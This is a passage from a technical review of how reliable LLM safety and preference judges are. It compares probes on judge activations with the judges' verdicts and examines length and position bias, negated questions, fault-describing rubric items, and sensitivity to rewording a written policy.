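| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
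| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

Both probes beat the raw verdict on all eight sets, the lens probe by an average of 0.117. The 50 judges come from only 21 model families, so they aren't independent tests, but the lens probe's lead is still 0.108 when each family counts as one unit.

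Averaging the verdict over both answer orders, which needs neither labels nor activations, removes a good part of that lead. The residual-stream probe still leads the order-averaged verdict by 0.39 on LLMBar and 0.22 on RewardBench 2. On the other six sets, the difference is between −0.03 and +0.06.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the surface-confound score predicts the lens probe's lead over the raw verdict. The rank correlation across the eight sets is 0.90, and it stays above 0.85 when any one set is left out. Across all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, a score 0.1 higher goes with a lead about 0.05 larger. They suggest reading a judge's activations when the score is at least 0.75. This threshold is a rule of thumb from these eight sets, and they say it should be rechecked in new settings. Their explanation is that length skews the verdict on sets with high scores, while the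 activations still hold better information.

A less interesting explanation fits the correlation equally well. A trained probe can use length on any set where length predicts the human label. This is clearest on RewardBench 2, where length alone scores 0.96, better than either probe, and the nine surface features together score 0.98. After the regression removed those features, the remaining signal was only 0.086 above the shuffled control, so most of the gain on RewardBench 2 probably comes from length. LLMBar is better evidence because more of the signal remains there.

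Outputs can also be wrong for reasons other than length. *Opening LLM Judges* cites *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), in which probes recovered information when a judge's probabilities for its numerical scores were badly calibrated. But when Mukherjee and Sitaram themselves tested judges that score one reply at a time against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage.

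### Equal numbers of labels

Since the probes learned from human labels, a fairer comparison uses the same labels to improve the judge's output. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 256 labels per benchmark, using LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The results are means over four judges:

| | Verdict | Lens probe | LoRA fine-tuning |
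| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.437 | 0.774 | 0.881 |
| JudgeBench | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.667 | 0.592 | 0.753 |
| Mean | 0.550 | 0.634 | 0.724 |

Fine-tuning beat the lens probe on two benchmarks and tied with it on the third. On LLMBar, fine-tuning could have taught the judges to prefer shorter answers, which a probe could also learn. Still, a judge's output can improve more from 256 labels than a lens probe does, which weakens the case that one has to examine the model's internals.

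The probe did better against a full fine-tune, which changes every weight. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge on 3,349 labels and tested it on 590 other items. The original judge scored 0.700, the fine-tuned judge 0.659 and a probe on the original judge 0.753. I don't put much weight on the fine-tuned judge's poor result, because they used default settings without searching for better ones and the training seems mainly to have taught the judge the required answer format. They explicitly don't claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning.

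They also tested simpler fixes on six judges and four benchmarks. Taking the majority of five verdicts gave a mean accuracy of 0.581, slightly above the raw verdict's 0.568. Prompting the judge to ignore length and position raised it to 0.617. The lens probe reached 0.682, but its lead came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it matched these fixes or did slightly worse.

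### Safety preferences

Two of the eight benchmarks contain judgments about harm, and the probes gained little on either. In HH-RLHF, people compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and both probes did slightly worse there than the order-averaged verdict.

The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is more directly about safety. It covers 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs and human trafficking. Language models wrote most of the requests, and instruction-tuned models from the Llama family wrote the replies. Annotators, with help from AI, labelled each exchange as safe or unsafe and graded the unsafe ones by severity. They also compared the replies to each request on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave a single overall preference. When both replies in a pair are harmful, a judge has to decide which is worse.

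The judges' raw verdicts matched the human preference 56.4% of the time. Order averaging, which asks the judge twice, raised this to 60.8%. The lens probe reached 62.2% and the residual-stream probe 64.7%, so order averaging accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

The better probe's remaining lead of 0.039 is small, but it is cleaner evidence than the much larger lead on LLMBar. Length predicts the safety preference no better than chance, so the probe can't have gained from a simple rule about length. It may still have learned how these annotators weigh one harm against another.

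The lead also depends on having enough labels. With 256, the lens probe did worse than the raw verdict (0.592 against 0.667). The experiment with the Mistral judge had far more labels across its benchmarks, but the probe still scored slightly lower than the judge itself on the safety pairs (0.707 against 0.716).

Noisy labels can't fully explain these weak results, because LoRA reached 0.753 with the same 256 labels. The harm is also unlikely to be hard to recognise, since a classifier that Ji and colleagues fine-tuned on their own data labelled single exchanges as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy. Comparing two replies is a different task, and the judges may well have information about each reply that doesn't lead to the right comparison, either in their verdicts or through a small linear probe.

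### Changing the verdicts from inside

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened in 41 of the judges while they ran, first to find out how early this could change the verdict. They ran a judge on a pair, ran it again with the replies swapped, and copied the residual stream just before the verdict from one run into the other, one layer at a time. If the emitted verdict changes, the copied activations contain something that the later layers act on. In the median judge, copying changed most verdicts from 58% of the way through the layers onward, but the early verdict read off with the lens didn't match the final one until 91%. These depths are rough because the researchers tried ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

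Position bias depends partly on a few attention heads, the units within an attention layer that carry information between tokens. Switching off the highest-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. Finding these heads required intervening on the model, because a common shortcut, which adds up each component's direct contribution to the output, agreed poorly with the effects of switching components off (a rank correlation of 0.31). Most of the biased effect passed through later components, which the shortcut ignores.

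For length bias, they found a direction in the residual stream that represents length and removed the activations' component along it. The measured bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter replies, but agreement with the human labels did not change.

I think this is the most informative of the interventions. If the judges had formed the right preference and length bias had overridden it, removing the bias should have corrected some of their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that recovering the preference requires reading the activations. A simpler explanation is that the judges never combined the relevant information into a preference. The experiment can't settle this, because removing one direction may disturb other computations or leave length information elsewhere.

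None of these experiments shows that a judge uses the information a probe reads to reach its verdict, since the verdict may depend on different activations. The depth at which an intervention can change a judge's verdict doesn't predict how much that judge gains from a probe (correlation 0.06). Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore avoid saying that a judge "knows" the better answer.

### Transfer to other judges and benchmarks

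The lens probe works only to a limited extent on judges and benchmarks it wasn't trained on, whereas a probe that had found a general sense of which reply is better should work on them too. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained one on 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth without using that judge's labels. Agreement with people rose by 0.077 on LLMBar, where the probe beat the new judge's verdict in 78% of cases, but fell by 0.007 on JudgeBench and by 0.031 on RewardBench 2. Adding length to the probe's inputs produced gains of about 0.3 on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but the researchers attribute most of that to the link between length and the labels in those sets.

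Probes did not transfer well between benchmarks. One trained on LLMBar and tested on RewardBench 2 lost 0.29. Probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the verdict in only one of the eight cases, though pooling the training data differently gave an average gain of 0.03. The LLMBar probe had evidently learned something specific to LLMBar, perhaps its link between brevity and quality. A safety team's labels from one kind of material may therefore not produce a usable probe for another.

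Where a probe suits the material, its choices can serve as training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs with a judge's verdicts, a probe's choices and the human preferences. They trained small models on each set of labels using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly ranked 46.3% of 80 held-out pairs after training on verdicts, 78.7% after training on probe labels and 82.5% after training on human labels.

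That is a large practical difference, but the comparison doesn't include labels from a rule that picks the shorter reply. That rule is right on about 80% of these items, so its labels might have worked as well. On RewardBench 2, where even the judges' verdicts produced models that scored above 0.9, probe labels raised the score by 0.011 to 0.026.

### Earlier evidence from contrast pairs

Before Mukherjee and Sitaram, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already found that probes can beat judges at comparing texts. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, they tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Like Burns and colleagues, they used contrast pairs. Each pair was the judge's answer completed in both ways, "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and "... Choice 2", and they applied the probes to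 the difference between the two versions' activations.

One probe was trained on human labels with logistic regression. The other used no labels and took the direction along which the differences varied most. On MT-Bench, where people compare chatbots' replies, both had F1 scores of about 0.8 and beat the order-averaged verdict. On six other datasets of text quality and common-sense reasoning, the unlabelled probe beat order-averaged prompting in every test case except one, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

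This is in some ways stronger evidence than the result on LLMBar, because the unlabelled probe can't have learned the annotators' policy or the benchmark's link between length and quality from labels. With Llama 3.1 70B, it also transferred well between datasets. Its F1 score on a given test set hardly depended on which dataset was used to find its direction, and on a set of story endings it was always at least 0.98. The supervised probes were less consistent, with transfer scores between 0.58 and 0.99.

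However, the verdict and the probe measured slightly different things. The verdict was produced before the judge had chosen an answer, while the probe used activations from a model that had just processed a completed choice. Maiya and colleagues note that their probes may have found features of how the model assesses a statement it has already made. Computing P(True) for each completed statement would give an output score for the same text the probe used.

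They also tested their probes on LLMBar, which bears on the worry about writing style. They trained the probes only on the ordinary items, so the probes couldn't learn from labels that the weaker model's reply tends to be correct in the adversarial sets. With Llama 3.1 70B, every method did worse on the adversarial items, but the probes' performance dropped less than the verdicts' on all but one subset. Some of the signal therefore seems to persist when the pairs are made differently, even though Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe did not work on a different benchmark.

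The two studies disagree on fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues used 5,000 labels with Gemma 2 models, and their supervised probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning at every model size. In the later comparison, which used different models, datasets and training settings, LoRA won with only 256 labels. Maiya and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overtake probes as the number of labels grows, so the number of labels alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

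Maiya and colleagues also tested whether judges use the probe's direction to choose between replies, and found evidence against it. They erased the direction from the last token at every layer of five judges and retested their verdicts on MT-Bench. F1 scores changed by no more than 0.03 for both kinds of probe. If the judges had relied on that direction, their verdicts should have got worse. The judges may have relied on a second copy of the information, but this experiment gives no reason to think that the probe had found what they use.

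### Probes on one model, verdicts from another

*JudgeBreak* compares probes and judges on a wider range of material, in 95 settings that include safety, summarisation, creative writing and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B chose the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best external evaluator. The external evaluators were reward models, which are trained to give each reply a numerical score, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt. The probes came first in 43 of the 95 settings.

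These figures don't measure the gap between what a model knows internally and what its verdicts show, because the activations came from Qwen3-32B and the competing verdicts from other models. Qwen3-32B may have been good at some of these tasks, so the right comparison would be with its own verdicts, averaged over both answer orders. The probes also learned from labels, while GPT-5.4 with the plain prompt did not. Optimising GPT-5.4's prompt reduced its disadvantage on some tasks.

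The largest gap was on expert-rated creative writing, where probes were 96% accurate and the reward models only 11% to 15%. The reward models ranked most pairs in the wrong order, so anyone with a few labels could have reversed their choices and been right 85% to 89% of the time. That would reduce the gap from about 80 points to roughly 10, which means the reward models' output already contained most of the information needed to choose the better answer.

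Every method did little better than guessing on data where annotators disagreed about quality. No method exceeded 57% accuracy on either of two such datasets, one of preferences across cultures and one of judgments about creativity.

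## Negated questions and negative criteria

Like the order of two replies, a negation in the question can change a judge's verdict. Suppose a judge reads the same response twice, once with the question "Is this response toxic?" and once with "Is this response non-toxic?" A consistent judge answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If it answers "yes" to both, one of the verdicts must be wrong. Researchers can find such contradictions without labels, but they need labels to tell which verdict is wrong.

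### How often judges contradict themselves

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put paired questions of this kind to 14 judges. Two of the four tasks concerned safety. The judges assessed 1,000 comments for toxicity in one, and in the other they read 300 attempts to get a model to help with a prohibited goal and decided whether each reply gave concrete guidance towards it. The other two tasks covered the truthfulness of answers and the grammar of sentences. The judges reasoned step by step before answering "Yes" or "No".

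Inconsistency is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same word twice. A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would score 50%, and one that always overlooked the negation would score 100%, however well it recognised toxic text. To measure ordinary variation between runs, Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts. Its verdicts differed in 0.8% of cases, compared with an inconsistency of 5.69% when the question was negated. They checked only GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge, so others may vary more between runs.

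| Judge | Inconsistency, prohibited goals | Inconsistency, toxicity | Average over four tasks | Leaning (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 2.1% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.7% | 3.2% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 5.5% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% | 7.4% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.1% | 34.2% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
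| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.0% | 4.8% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.7% | 70.9% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.7% | 5.7% | 16.7% | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.0% | 44.9% | 59.5% | −18.2 |

Larger judges usually did better, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs, compared with only 5.7% for the 7B version. The 14B model's rate is too far above 50% to come from random guessing. It must usually have answered both questions with the same word, and a test with only one of the questions might not have revealed this.

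The median judge contradicted itself on about 11% of the pairs about prohibited goals and about 6% of the toxicity pairs. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the negated question asked whether the reply avoided giving concrete guidance, which isn't the exact opposite of providing it. One reply about stealing from a charity suggested setting up a fake charity and asking for donations on social media. GPT-5 said the reply was too vague to count as providing guidance, but also that it didn't avoid guidance, because it described a specific tactic. People might also hesitate over such a reply, but GPT-5 gave contradictory descriptions of what it contains.

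The last column of the table is the share of "yes" answers across both questions, minus 50 percentage points. A consistent judge scores zero because it answers "yes" exactly once per pair. All four Llama models leaned towards agreeing and all four OpenAI models towards rejecting, while the Qwen models were mixed. Most of these leanings are small, but a judge with a small leaning can still contradict itself often, because double "yes" and double "no" answers cancel out. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has almost no leaning but contradicts itself on two thirds of the pairs.

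A judge's bias towards "yes" or "no" affects safety differently depending on how the question is worded. A judge biased towards "no" will miss harmful text when asked "Is this toxic?" and raise false alarms when asked "Is this non-toxic?"

Averaging over a question and its negation would cancel a constant bias toward "yes" or "no", much as averaging over both orders cancels position bias. But it would make the result worse if the judge overlooked the negation. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on both questions for a toxic comment. The first answer is right, but the averaged probability that the comment is toxic is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which doesn't indicate whether it is toxic.

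Villuri and colleagues report a result that looks like an overlooked negation. When they negated the question of whether a conclusion followed, the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model they tested fell to 38%. The model still answered "yes" most of the time, but 32 of its 40 "no" answers were for invalid conclusions, where "no" was the right answer to the original question but the wrong answer to the negated one.

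### Rubric items that describe faults

Rubrics can build the same problem into the scoring. A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge marks one at a time as met or not met. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points, so "met" means that the response did something bad. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, use 12,337 expert-written criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. The score of a response is

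score = Σ p_j m_j / Σ max(p_j, 0)

where p_j is the point value of criterion j, and m_j is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise.

One of their questions comes from a person whose former friend is suing to recover money the friend says was a loan. Three of the criteria reward strengths in the answer and are worth 6, 7 and 6 points. Two others penalise faults. An answer loses 8 points if it accepts without question that the money was a loan, and 6 if it advises the user to admit this as a litigation strategy. If the rubric had only these five criteria, an answer with all three strengths and neither fault would score 19/19, or 100%. If the judge marked the 8-point fault as "met" because the answer had handled that issue well, the score would drop to 11/19, or 58%. If the judge instead marked that fault as "not met" because the answer had handled the issue badly, the answer would keep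 8 points it should lose.

Judge prompts contain long explanations to keep judges from misreading negative criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces the prompt for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, which tells the judge to assess whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with nearly the same text and a worked example. In the example, a user asks whether smoking is healthy, the assistant correctly replies that it isn't, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct mark is "false", which is easy to mistake for a bad mark for the assistant. Another prompt in the paper tells the judge to check whether the response has the fault described, rather than go by words such as "not" and "avoid".

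*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a program, rather than the judge, to reverse the marks for faults. The judge gets a separate prompt for faults, which the paper calls pitfalls, and answers only whether the pitfall is present. The program then converts "present" to 0 and "not present" to 1. This seems better than a longer explanation, because code reverses a mark the same way every time. Some negation remains because some pitfalls are omissions, which count as present when something is missing.

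The warnings suggest that developers have run into reversed marks, but these studies don't report how often this happens. Chen and colleagues found that their judge agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items, but that figure combines positive and negative criteria. Reporting agreement separately for each would be an easy first check for reversed marks. The distinction also matters for other rubric errors. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge answered "true" more often when it marked all the criteria in one call, which raises a response's score on positive criteria and lowers it on negative ones.

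### What a negation changes in the activations

These failures could occur because the model hardly registers the negation, or because it registers the negation and still produces the wrong word. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, using open questions rather than judgments. They negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) calls this failure negation blindness. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

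Yoon and colleagues then compared activations at the last token of the plain and negated prompts, using cases where the model had changed its answer appropriately. In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" shifted the activations in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so later layers use it. The shift suppresses the original answer and promotes another of the same type, such as "Paris". When the original answer has strong support, the suppression can be too weak, so a model can represent a negation internally and still fail to change its answer.

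*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in multiple-choice questions. Models often answered inconsistently when told to support options in one prompt and eliminate them in another. Swapping certain activations between the two prompts changed the answers and made them agree more often.

### Negation in the text being judged

The material a judge reads can also contain negation. Inserting "not" turns a demeaning claim about a group into a rejection of that claim, and a probe for harm should respond to the difference. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested this with matched harmful and safe statements on 16 models of 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including a Llama 3 guard.

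They completed each statement with "Yes" and with "No" and trained probes by contrast-consistent search, the method without labels that Burns and colleagues introduced. This gives four scores per pair. Write s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe statement should get about the same score as rejecting the harmful one, so s₊ should be close to h₋, and s₋ close to h₊. The first metric, polar consistency, measures the departure from this:

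PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] · sign(s₊ − h₊) · sign(h₋ − s₋)

The two signs make PC negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The second metric, the contradiction index, is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

Good results have a PC just above zero and a low CI. For example, if s₊, s₋, h₊ and h₋ are 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89, PC is 0.001 and CI is 0.17. If they are 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46, both statements are accepted, PC is −0.21 and CI is 0.74.

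Neither PC nor CI is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a PC of zero, and one of the researchers' examples of a probe with no clear preference has a CI of 0.13, lower than in the good example. The metrics also can't show which statement the probe favours, because a probe that consistently prefers harmful statements gets nearly the same values as one that consistently prefers safe ones. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also report how accurately the probe's scores separate safe statements from harmful ones.

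One dataset has 625 pairs of statements that differ only by a negation. "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe can't do well just by detecting the word. A control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average in the larger models. Switching to a dataset that also included rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. These comparisons cover only cases where accuracy reached at least 62.5%.

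This is reasonable evidence that the activations combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. It is weaker evidence that they represent harm, because replacing "not" removes the only difference in meaning within each pair, and almost any reader of the text would then fail to tell the two sentences apart. The separation was also modest. Guessing would score 50%, and even in the larger models accuracy reached 75% in only 28% of layers. Sadiekh and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own verdicts, so their results don't show whether there is an internal–output gap.

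### Why probes can fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that truth probes trained on affirmative statements can also fail on negated ones. Such a probe may score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this with two directions in the activations. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

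τg + τπq

The direction g represents truth regardless of negation, while the contribution of q reverses when the statement is negated. In affirmative statements π is always 1, so a probe trained only on them is fitted to the sum g + q and can't separate the two directions. If its weights equal that sum, and g and q are perpendicular, its score on a negated statement is τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²). The probe then works if g is longer than q, performs at chance if they are equal in length, and gives reversed answers if q is longer.

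Whether q or g is stronger depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and g for about 10%, but g was dominant by the middle layers. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used statements about cities and found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2. One represents whether the statement is true, one whether it would be true without the negation, and one whether it contains a negation. The second corresponds to q, since τπ is 1 exactly when the claim without the negation is true.

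*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. Its test counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold for practical use.

Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements would let it separate the two directions. A safety probe trained only on affirmative harmful claims might flag text that rejects those claims.

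### A probe and a verdict from the same judge

At least one study has compared a probe with the same judge's verdict on negated safety questions. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether replies from BeaverTails, a set with human safety labels, were safe. They then negated the question or reversed the meaning of the answer words. Their score for the verdict is the difference between the logits of the two possible answer words. The table gives AUROCs for this score and for the probes:

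| Instruction | Verdict score | Probe from the plain question | Same probe, corrected | Probe trained on this instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question, "Yes" means safe | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| Negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| "No" means safe | 0.793 | 0.522 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| "False" means safe | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.890 | 0.884 |

On the plain question, the probe and the verdict were almost equally good. Negating the question lowered the verdict's score by 0.112, while a probe trained on the negated question lost only 0.022. The activations therefore still separated safe replies from unsafe ones even when the verdict did so less well.

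The probe trained on the plain question did worse than chance on the negated one. It read the final layer just before the answer, where the activations also reflect the word the model is about to output. With the plain question, "safe" and "Yes" go together, so a probe can learn to detect an upcoming "Yes". In tests on whether answers were correct, the probe failed where the model properly reversed its answer to the negated question. Where the model didn't reverse its answer, its verdict was what failed. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, the probe's AUROC under negation was 0.174, so it ranked most pairs of correct and incorrect answers backwards.

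To correct the probe, Jang and colleagues recorded the activations for the same text under two instructions and subtracted one from the other. What the two have in common cancels, leaving the effect of the instruction. Over many texts, these differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. If the columns of E are these directions, the corrected probe has the weights

w′ = w − EEᵀw

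Finding the directions in E requires no safety labels, although training the original probe does. For the safety task, E was found using different answer formats and pairs of plain and negated questions about correctness, but never the negated safety question. In the correctness tests, removing the same number of random directions as in E made no difference.

Those tests also show that the problem arises in the later layers. Halfway through the layers, the uncorrected probe scored 0.786 on the plain question and 0.783 on the negated one. At nine tenths of the depth, the scores were 0.813 and 0.632. Reading a middle layer would therefore avoid much of the problem, though accuracy on plain questions would be slightly lower.

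Another of their experiments answers the objection that the probe's advantage comes from human labels. They trained a probe on the model's own verdicts on the plain correctness question, corrected it, and applied it to the activations under the negated question. On items where the model's verdicts on the two questions contradicted each other, the probe predicted the plain-question verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. The information that led to that verdict was still decodable when the model gave the opposite one.

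This comes closer to justifying the word "knows" than most of the evidence from factual questions, because the same model outputs what the probe finds when the question is worded plainly. The plain wording also makes the probe largely unnecessary here. The corrected probe scored 0.891 on the negated safety question and the verdict scored 0.894 on the plain one, so a developer who can choose the wording is better off asking the plain question.

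Developers can't always avoid negative wording in rubrics. The judges that Jang and colleagues tested answered directly, while Hwang and colleagues' judges reasoned first. A useful next experiment would use criteria that describe faults, with human labels for whether each response has the fault. It would compare a judge's "met" score with a probe on the same judge and with the judge's verdict on a positively worded version of each criterion. If the positive version did as well as the probe, rewriting the rubric would be enough.

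## Written rubrics and safety policies

Wording a criterion positively removes one source of error, but the judge still has to apply it. Safety judges usually work from a written standard, either a policy that defines what counts as unsafe or a rubric of separate items. Alloula and colleagues use a common type of policy, in which the judge decides which of five harm categories a request belongs to, if any, and how severe it is. The policy defines which combinations of category and severity are unsafe. For example, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" falls under violence and hate, but its severity is low because it is neutral information, so the right verdict is "safe".

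They write these two steps as

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

where x is the request, s is the policy, h extracts the category and severity, and g applies the policy to them. To separate misunderstanding from misreporting, the formula needs one more step, r, which turns the result into the word or number that the judge outputs:

verdict = r(g(h(x), s))

A judge fails at h if it doesn't recognize a slang term for a drug, and at g if it recognizes the term but applies its own standard of harm instead of the policy's. In both cases the judge never computes the right mark, so there is none to recover, although a probe trained on enough labelled examples may derive one from other information in the activations. The judge has the right mark internally without reporting it only if the error occurs at r.

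### Rewording a policy and loosening it

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether verdicts depend on a policy's content or on its phrasing. The judges read records of AI agents at work, taken from two public benchmarks, and labelled each record safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers kept the records fixed and rewrote the policy in three ways that preserved its meaning. They restructured sentences, replaced words with others of equal force ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, exceptions and burden of proof.

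Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when they get an identical prompt again, so the researchers subtracted that noise:

excess = P(verdict changes after rewording) − P(verdict changes on an identical rerun)

In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

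| Judge | Identical rerun | Excess, all rewordings | Excess, exceptions moved | Strict policy made lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. Gemini was most sensitive to sentence structure, with an excess of 10.4%. It also returned unreadable output for 153 of the reworded prompts. Counting each of these as a changed verdict would raise its overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

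The last column shows that judges respond to a policy's content. When the policy became more lenient, 516 verdicts changed across the five judges, and 515 of them went from unsafe to safe. Loosening the policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, while rewording it changed about 10% at most. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. However, the direction of the changes is only weak evidence of understanding, because a judge could become more lenient about everything without applying the new threshold to individual records.

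A stable verdict can also be wrong. In one of their examples, an agent rightly refuses a clearly illegal request. The judge called the record unsafe every time it ran with the original policy, but safe after the exceptions were moved to the front, although none of them applied. This change shouldn't have affected the verdict, but it seems to have corrected it.

The researchers also report that 18% to 43% of all verdict changes were unreasonable, meaning that the rewording preserved the policy's meaning and that strict and lenient human labels agreed on the record. They didn't subtract rerun noise from these figures. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge in the study, has a share of 31%, but rewording changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning it did, so there is little evidence that it is sensitive to wording.

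Because only two verdicts are possible, a judge that changes its verdict between wordings was right under one of them, which makes it less likely that the judge couldn't read the record. The judges also mostly changed their verdicts on different records. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the records where at least one did, so a few especially difficult records can't explain the result. Averaging a judge's verdicts over several equivalent wordings might remove much of this error without access to activations, and Weng and colleagues suggest testing this.

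### Definitions that depart from a judge's training

A loosened policy may still be close to what a judge learned in training. Alloula and colleagues tested definitions of safety that were further from it. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a harm category unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the 13 judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, although more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

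Removing the original definition from the prompt, however, barely changed accuracy (by 0.02 at most). Ordinary safety benchmarks can't reveal this problem, because a judge that makes no use of the policy will still score well whenever the policy resembles what the judge learned in training.

Differences between the tests may explain why these results look inconsistent with the large shifts that Weng and colleagues found. Human labels changed between a strict and a lenient standard on half of the records in their main sample, so a judge could reasonably give either verdict on those records. By contrast, few developers would train a judge to treat a request for self-harm resources as harmful.

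Two further tests help locate the failure. In the first, only mentions of ball sports counted as unsafe. Most judges labelled every item correctly, so they can follow an arbitrary definition. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, mislabelled 15% to 45% of the items that were harmful in the ordinary sense but "safe" under the sports definition. Two guard models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, also did poorly.

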